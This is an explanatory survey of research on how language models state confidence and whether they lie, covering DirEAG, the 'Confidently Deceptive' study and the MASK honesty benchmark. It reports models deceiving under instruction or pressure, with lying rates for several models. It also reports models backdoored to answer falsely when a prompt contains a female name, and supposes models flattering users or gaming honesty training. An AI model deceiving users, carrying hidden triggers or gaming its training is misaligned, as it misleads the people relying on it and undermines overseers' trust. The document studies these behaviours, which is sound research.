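Users who can't retrain a model can ask it several times and combine the numbers. Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, use five prompts that range from cautious to highly confident. Each prompt produces an answer and a stated confidence. Their method first corrects each confidence for the bias of its prompt, using problems with known answers. It then adds up the evidence for each answer, and counts doubt as evidence that none of the answers is right. A Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to turn accumulated evidence into probabilities, supplies the last step:

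$$P(a) = \frac{\alpha(a)}{\alpha(\text{none}) + \sum_b \alpha(b)}$$

Each α is a small starting value plus the evidence for that option. Suppose three corrected reports give Geneva 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two give Lyon 0.8 and 0.6. With equal weights and a starting value of 0.1, Geneva has 2.5 and Lyon 1.5. The doubt left over in each report (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4) counts toward "none", which has 1.3 with its starting value. Geneva's probability is 2.5/5.3, or 0.47, and "none" gets 0.25. A plain vote would give Geneva 60% and assign no probability to both cities being wrong. Finally, the method rescales the result to match accuracy on other problems with known answers.

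The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on school mathematics and a harder set:

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy (harder) | Calibration error (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 76% | 0.22 | 35% | 0.59 |
| Average of five stated confidences | 90% | 0.10 | 46% | 0.13 |
| Agreement among five samples | 93% | 0.02 | 56% | 0.21 |
| Dirichlet method | 89% | 0.03 | 45% | 0.06 |

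On the easier problems, simple agreement was more accurate and better calibrated. On the harder ones, the Dirichlet method was much better calibrated but 11 points less accurate. The calibration comparison favours the Dirichlet method, because Xu and colleagues fitted it to known answers and did not rescale agreement in the same way.

Stated confidence added more in a weaker model. For Mistral 7B on school mathematics, the average of five stated confidences had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for agreement among the sampled answers.

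### Instructions to persuade or deceive

A model's stated confidence can reflect how convincing it is trying to be rather than how likely its answer is to be true. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) separated these in *Confidently Deceptive* by asking the model, for every answer, how likely the answer was to be correct (reported belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (commitment).

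One study varied the instructions given to three open models. On a set of ethical dilemmas, Qwen3-32B reported an average commitment of 0.44 and a belief of 0.07 when it was told to give a false answer that appeared honest. When it was also told to report the highest confidence it could justify, its commitment rose to 0.85, while its belief remained low, at 0.05. The other two models showed the same pattern, with smaller increases in commitment.

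Asking the model to be persuasive, without asking it to say anything false, had less consistent effects. Among Qwen's deceptive answers, commitment rose by 0.17 and belief by 0.07 in one test, while both rose by about 0.1 in another. So the tone of the instructions can still affect the belief figure, even when the question asks only about truth.

Commitment matters because readers respond to it. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, they said 78% of the time that they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. They hadn't seen the commitment numbers, so they were responding to the text, though perhaps to something other than how confident it sounded.

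When the researchers showed Qwen and GPT-OSS the false answers they had been instructed to give to the dilemmas, in a new conversation without the instruction, the models' reported belief in those answers was still about 0.05. Low belief also helped identify deceptive answers that nobody had requested, with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.88 for Qwen and GLM. However, the program that labelled answers as deceptive was given the expected answer and usually labelled replies that matched it as not deceptive. Low belief may therefore have partly identified wrong answers rather than attempts to mislead.

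Training can remove the difference in belief between correct and false answers. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained a female name. Two of these models assigned their false answers average beliefs of 0.84 and 0.87, about as high as for correct answers.

### What a report adds to repeated samples

Keeling and Street's objection that a stated confidence is itself a random draw applies to all these numbers. Each stated confidence also comes from a single conversation, usually after an answer has already appeared there. A "90%" that follows "Geneva" may not reflect the replies that would have named Lyon.

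A model's stated confidence can contain information that other measures miss. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) asks whether this number may simply repeat the token probabilities or may come from a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence helped predict when four models would decline to answer, even after controlling for token probabilities. This supports the second possibility, although stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at identifying right answers. A model could also report doubt about a mistake it makes in every sample, which counting answers can't reveal.

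A model's stated confidence is most informative when compared with its sampled answers. Suppose two models each name Geneva in six replies out of ten. The first states about 60% confidence after each Geneva reply, which matches how often it gives that answer. The second states 95% whichever city it names, so its stated confidence doesn't indicate how much its answers vary. Without special training, most models tested so far behave more like the second.

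## What honesty requires of a speaker with many possible answers

A model misleads its user about how settled its answer is if it answers "Geneva" and gives its confidence as 95% when four in ten of its replies would name another city. It is harder to say whether the model is dishonest, because a dishonest person says something other than what they believe, and the model's conflicting replies leave it unclear what it believes.

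### The published norms

In an influential early account, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) argue that an honest assistant should give accurate information about the world with calibrated confidence. It should also be honest about itself, including its abilities, the limits of its knowledge and, as far as possible, its internal state. They don't think imitating a humble expert is enough, so the belief that matters is the system's own rather than that of a character it plays.

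A model's accuracy can differ from the agreement among its samples. Honesty about the world then favours reporting the accuracy, but honesty about the model itself may favour reporting the agreement.

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate truthfulness from honesty. A truthful system avoids saying what is false, while an honest one avoids saying what it doesn't believe. They prefer truthfulness as a public standard, partly because outsiders can check a statement against the facts without working out what the system believes. They propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements a system should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false.

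Under Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Persuasive essays and role-play that a user has requested are exempt, because both sides understand that the words don't express Claude's own view. The relevant belief is Claude's, not that of every character the network can write. If a user asks Claude to play a museum guide and the guide says the congress met in Geneva, Claude has not made that claim itself. The exemption doesn't cover an unqualified answer of "Turin" when nobody asked for a role.

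OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026, reorganising the guidance around five values listed in its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". An assistant is a role, but "GPT" could mean the network, the character or the product, so the change doesn't settle whose knowledge and uncertainty the model should report. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

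*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the Claude constitution's emphasis on character. The difference matters when a model's answers vary. A single answer of "Turin", given without any hedge, can break a rule about expressing uncertainty, but it is weak evidence about the model's character, which shows in the pattern of many replies.

### How MASK finds a belief

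Anyone who wants to measure honesty has to decide what counts as a belief when a model's answers differ. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, made this decision for a test of 1,500 scenarios that tempt a model to say something false. Most scenarios go through these steps:

1. The researchers give the model a pressure prompt, which might ask for a press statement that would benefit from a falsehood. Each prompt concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.
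2. They ask the model about the same claim three more times without pressure, telling it only that it is a helpful assistant. For yes-or-no claims they add two related questions.
3. A second language model works out which answer each reply gives. "Some people say" counts as no answer.
4. If the neutral answers agree with one another and the answer under pressure contradicts them, the researchers count a lie.

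If the neutral answers disagree, the researchers record that the model has no belief, so whatever it said under pressure can't count as a lie. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard for the test, describes such a model as lacking "a stable belief". In 27% of the leaderboard's scenarios, the prompt supplies the facts, so the researchers don't ask the model what it believes.

MASK therefore defines the model's belief as the stable answer of its default assistant. By this definition, a model whose answers about the clockmakers split six-three-one usually has no belief about them.

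Three questions are a small sample, though. Suppose a model, with or without pressure, says yes 60% of the time when asked whether the congress met in Geneva. Its three neutral answers will agree 28% of the time. If the test stopped there, it would record a lie in about 12% of trials, even though the pressure had no effect. Adding two related questions, answered independently with the same odds, would reduce this to about 4%.

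Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the listener to accept as true. They choose scenarios in which the output could plausibly deceive someone, and exclude obvious fiction, rather than test for the intention in each reply. This is reasonable for a press statement, but it gives a random slip and a deliberate falsehood the same label.

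They have some evidence that most of the lies are not just slips. After GPT-4o answered under pressure, they asked it a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure, and counted a "no" as an admission that it had lied. These admissions matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. However, a model that had merely given an unusual answer the first time might also answer "no" to the follow-up.

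### What the scores count as honest

A model's MASK score is the percentage of scenarios in which it does not lie. The table compares four of the models that Ren and colleagues tested:

| | Honest | Lie | Neither | MASK score | Honest answers as a share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4 | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5 | 33% |
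| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0 | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9 | 51% |

The smallest model has the highest score because "neither" includes evasive replies and questions on which the model has no belief. A model that knows almost nothing has few beliefs to lie about. Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score. In the forum discussion *The MASK Benchmark*, a commenter proposed the measure in the last column, which ignores the "neither" cases and puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet well ahead.

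Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computation were more accurate but scored lower on honesty. The link between computation and lower honesty weakened but did not disappear when they left out questions on which a model had no belief. Smaller models therefore seem more honest partly, but not entirely, because they lack stable beliefs.

In a stricter version, the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if any of the ten replies contradicted the model's belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of lying rose from 26.6% to 42.1%, and GPT-4o's from 44.5% to 63.0%. Claude's lies were concentrated on certain prompts. If it had had an independent 26.6% chance of lying in every run, it would have lied at least once on about 95% of prompts. On the prompts where it did lie, it lied in roughly 63% of runs, so most of its lies were not rare sampling accidents.

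Newer models score much higher. The leaderboard uses 500 unpublished scenarios. On it, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3 with extended reasoning, compared with 72.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and 53.0 for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

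These scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from honest answers and how much from evasion. According to Scale Labs, about 25–35% of replies are evasive or lack a belief, depending on the model. If Claude Sonnet 4 falls in that range, it answers honestly in 60–70% of scenarios and lies in fewer than 5%.

A model could also get a perfect score on MASK while giving unhedged answers about the clockmakers that change from one conversation to the next. MASK measures whether a model contradicts a stable belief under pressure, and doesn't penalise it for sounding sure when it has no stable belief.

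### Five norms for a single reply

Norms for a single reply have to cover the unstable answers that MASK sets aside. The table applies five candidate norms to three situations. In the first, ten replies split six-three-one among three cities. In the second, all ten replies name Lyon although the congress met in Geneva, which is a self-consistent error. In the third, two users ask the same question of a model with the six-three-one split, and its ordinary replies would be "Geneva" to one and "Lyon" to the other, each stated with full confidence. Two random replies from this model name different cities 54% of the time.

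The calibrated figures use the earlier example's assumption that the model is right 80% of the time when all its samples agree and 40% of the time when 60% agree.

| Norm | Six-three-one split | All ten wrongly name Lyon | Two users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say only what repeated questioning would bear out | "I don't know" | "Lyon" | both hear "I don't know" |
| Give the most common answer | "Geneva" | "Lyon" | both hear "Geneva" |
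| Report the spread | "Probably Geneva, possibly Lyon, less likely Turin" | "Lyon" | both hear the same three cities |
| Report a calibrated chance of being right | "Geneva, 40% likely" | "Lyon, 80% likely" | both hear "Geneva, 40% likely" |
| Name the persona that speaks | "As a Swiss museum guide, I'd say Geneva" | "As a museum guide, I'd say Lyon" | each hears which persona is answering |

A model could state only the answers it would give consistently if asked the same question repeatedly, which applies MASK's test of belief to ordinary speech. This rule prevents contradictory answers, but it needs a threshold for consistency, and any threshold strict enough to exclude an answer given 60% of the time also withholds a useful lead. A historian with time to check would rather hear "try the Geneva archives" than "I don't know".

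Always giving the most common answer keeps users from getting contradictory answers, but it hides the disagreement among the samples. Users can't tell an answer with a 60% share from one with a 100% share. The most common answers to logically linked questions can also contradict each other, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

Reporting the spread accurately represents the model's answers and shows both users that the answer is unsettled. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, such as Lyon in all ten replies, there is no spread to report. Only a calibrated probability leaves some doubt in that case, because it uses the model's past error rate on similar questions. Somebody has to collect that record and decide which questions are similar. The probability also omits the alternatives, so a user who hears "Geneva, 40% likely" doesn't learn that Lyon is the next place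 to look.

Naming the persona behind an answer works when a prompt has set that persona and the disagreement results from it. It suits questions of interpretation better than questions of fact. When no prompt has set a persona, nobody knows which one, if any, produced a reply. If a single unsure Assistant wrote all ten replies, a label such as "Swiss museum guide" would be false.

A model can combine some of these norms in one sentence. "Probably Geneva, possibly Lyon, but I'm wrong about half the time on congresses this obscure" gives the user possible answers and a warning. On a question of fact, if the chance that an answer is right differs from the chance that the model would repeat it, the chance of being right should take priority, because a user deciding whether to trust "Geneva" mainly needs to know whether it is true. Models may need help to produce such figures, since most tested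 so far report the spread of their own answers poorly.

The case of the two users also depends on why their answers differ. According to Constantin, under the revised Model Spec the model should use context such as past chats and memories, so it may receive different text even when two people type the same question. If the model tells a user in Lyon "Lyon" because it predicts that she would like that answer, it breaks another of the Spec's rules, against telling people what it thinks they want to hear. If the difference comes from chance, the model hasn't flattered anyone, but it has still confidently given at least one user a wrong answer. Researchers could distinguish these two causes by swapping the users' histories and sampling many replies with each.

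### When a stray answer is a lie

Suppose the congress met in Geneva, and one user receives the reply that names Turin. That reply is better called a mistake than a lie. On the usual definition, speakers lie only if they believe that what they say is false and intend to mislead, and disagreement from nine other replies doesn't establish either condition. If beliefs belong to individual conversations, the conversation that produced "Turin" may not have contained any contrary belief. If the network as a whole believes that the congress met in Geneva, the reply contradicts that belief, but drawing an answer at random is not the same as intending to deceive.

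The reply is also careless if the system could have detected that its answer was unstable but stated it flatly anyway. This is close to what Evans and colleagues call a negligent falsehood, though their term covers only false statements, and the carelessness doesn't depend on the answer being false. The six flat "Geneva" replies came from the same unsettled process and gave users no more warning. Similarly, a doctor who guesses between two diagnoses and states one as certain is careless even if the guess is right.

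A change in the answer distribution can be evidence of dishonesty, not just carelessness. Suppose Turin's share of the answers rises from 10% to 70% when the prompt says that the user works for Turin's tourist board and needs a historical claim for a brochure. The prompt contains no new evidence about 1897, so the incentive has probably influenced the answer. MASK would usually record no belief here, and therefore no lie, because the neutral answers disagree. Comparing the whole distribution with and without the incentive would reveal the shift. Researchers would also need a control prompt that mentions Turin without giving a reason to favour it, because mentioning a city can make a model more likely to name it.

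### Ten replies and a spokesperson

Companies and committees can also issue a single statement even when their members disagree. In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that a group can assert something through an authorized spokesperson, even one who has no opinion on the matter. A group lies if it states something it believes is false, intending to deceive.

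This definition depends on what a group believes. One view is that a group believes whatever its members jointly accept as its position. Lackey objects with the case of a tobacco company whose members all know that smoking is dangerous but jointly accept, for the sake of profit, that it is safe. If joint acceptance were enough for belief, the company would believe that smoking is safe and would not be lying when it said so. Lackey instead ties a group's belief to what a significant share of its decision-making members actually believe, and requires that their reasons fit together.

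If we treat the ten replies as members of a group, the one that names Turin is like a spokesperson who speaks without consulting colleagues. It still has a kind of authority, because the developer offers every reply as its product's answer. The group has misspoken, but without a plan to deceive, it hasn't lied.

The tobacco company also shows that consistent answers are not enough for sincerity. Suppose a developer took money from Lyon's tourist board and trained its model to name Lyon. All ten replies would agree, both under neutral questioning and under pressure. MASK would record Lyon as the model's belief, and the replies would satisfy the norms based on repeated questioning, the most common answer and the spread. The developer would be the clearest liar, because its staff know the answer is wrong. If the model still had an internal record of Geneva as the answer after the training, that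 would be evidence that it, too, was saying something it didn't believe.

The analogy with a group is weak in several ways. A company's members exist before the press conference, hold opinions and can object to what the spokesperson plans to say. A sample exists only as the software writes it and has no access to the other samples. Members can also contribute different evidence, while ten samples all draw on the same parameters.

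The comparison with a group fits better when a system samples ten answers, compares them and then publishes one, because all ten are available to it when it responds. If the answers split six-three-one and the system published "Turin" without qualification because a sponsor preferred that answer, this would be much closer to a group lie than any single random reply is.

### Keeping an answer while doubting its grounds

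A model can also seem to disagree with itself within one conversation, by answering "Geneva" and then saying that it has no good grounds for the answer. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, studies a philosophical version of this conflict called epistemic akrasia, in which an agent believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify that belief. Agolli argues that requiring such an agent to give up the belief can make it worse at telling sound reasoning from unsound.

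In Agolli's invented example, an agent has reached 1,000 conclusions, and an evaluator warns that the reasoning behind each one is probably defective. The warnings are right nine times in ten, so 100 of the conclusions rest on sound reasoning. The agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each unsound one. An internal signal is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and 45 of the 900 unsound ones. The agent can't use this signal when it assesses itself, and relies on a different clue.

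| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep those with the signal | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Keep those with the signal that the self-assessment also approves | 38 | 1 | 37 |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but letting it veto the agent's conclusions lowers the score from 50 to 37, because it is wrong about 57 of the 101 it would veto. An assessment that is reliable in general can be unreliable in the cases where it disagrees with another good source of information. Similarly, a majority vote's accuracy over a whole test doesn't measure how often the vote is right when it overrules a particular sample.

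The agent's doubts are still useful when it reports its conclusions. Of the conclusions it keeps, 38 of the 39 it approves in its self-assessment are sound, compared with 57 of the 101 it disputes. Suppose reporting a sound conclusion adds a point, reporting an unsound one subtracts a point, and each check subtracts 0.2 points and catches every error. The agent would score 13 points by reporting the disputed conclusions unchecked and 36.8 by checking them first.

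Agolli concludes that an agent may have good reason to keep a belief while qualifying what it reports. In the case of the clockmakers, a model can keep believing it was Geneva and still be honest about its doubts by saying, "I think it was Geneva, but I can't point to a good source, so check before you rely on it."

It is uncertain whether any current model is in this position. The numbers are invented, and Agolli notes that no study has yet measured a signal of sound reasoning, as opposed to correct answers. For a model to be akratic, it would have to use the belief as a premise in its later reasoning and act on it, while its doubt affected how it reported the conclusion or whether it asked for a check. Contrary outputs to two different prompts would not be enough to establish this. Ten separate conversations about the clockmakers don't meet the condition either, because no single agent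 continues across them and holds both "Geneva" and "Lyon".

Agolli's argument also applies to training models to be honest. Rewarding agreement between an agent's conclusions and its self-assessments can improve either one, or it can teach the agent to approve whatever it concludes. Training a model's hedges to match the spread of its answers carries a similar risk. If the training can also change the answers, the model could meet the target by naming Geneva every time and sounding certain. Its hedging would then match its answers exactly, though it had learned nothing about the congress. Developers can guard against this by also checking accuracy and whether the answers still vary on questions the model can't answer.

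### The case against reporting the spread

Listing the alternatives to every claim would make many replies too long. A short biography might contain twenty claims, each of which would reappear in 95% of fresh samples. The chance that a fresh sample would repeat all twenty is only 36%, so the biography as a whole is unstable even though each claim looks stable. A more practical reply would mark only the two or three weakest claims.

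Percentages can also suggest more precision than the samples provide. Ten replies give only a rough estimate of Geneva's share, which also changes with the sampling temperature. A reader may take "60% Geneva" to mean that 60% of historians favour Geneva, or that Geneva has a 60% chance of being right, but the samples don't establish either claim. "Probably Geneva, possibly Lyon" gives the useful information without suggesting either one.

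The most serious objection is that some of the spread may have nothing to do with doubt about the facts. Careful grouping can merge different wordings of one answer, but it can't correct for the wording of the question. For example, a model might answer Geneva in 60% of samples when asked "Which city hosted the congress?" but in 45% when asked "Where did the clockmakers meet?" The user typed only one of these questions, so the spread would partly reflect the phrasing they happened to choose. A system could average over several rewordings, but this would take more samples, and a rewording might change the meaning.

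The question may also be ambiguous. Suppose two associations of clockmakers held congresses in 1897, one in Geneva and one in Lyon, and the model knows about both. It might name Geneva in some replies and Lyon in others, depending on which association it takes the question to be about. "Probably Geneva, possibly Lyon" would misdescribe what the model knows, since both answers are right. An honest reply would mention both congresses and ask which one the user meant.
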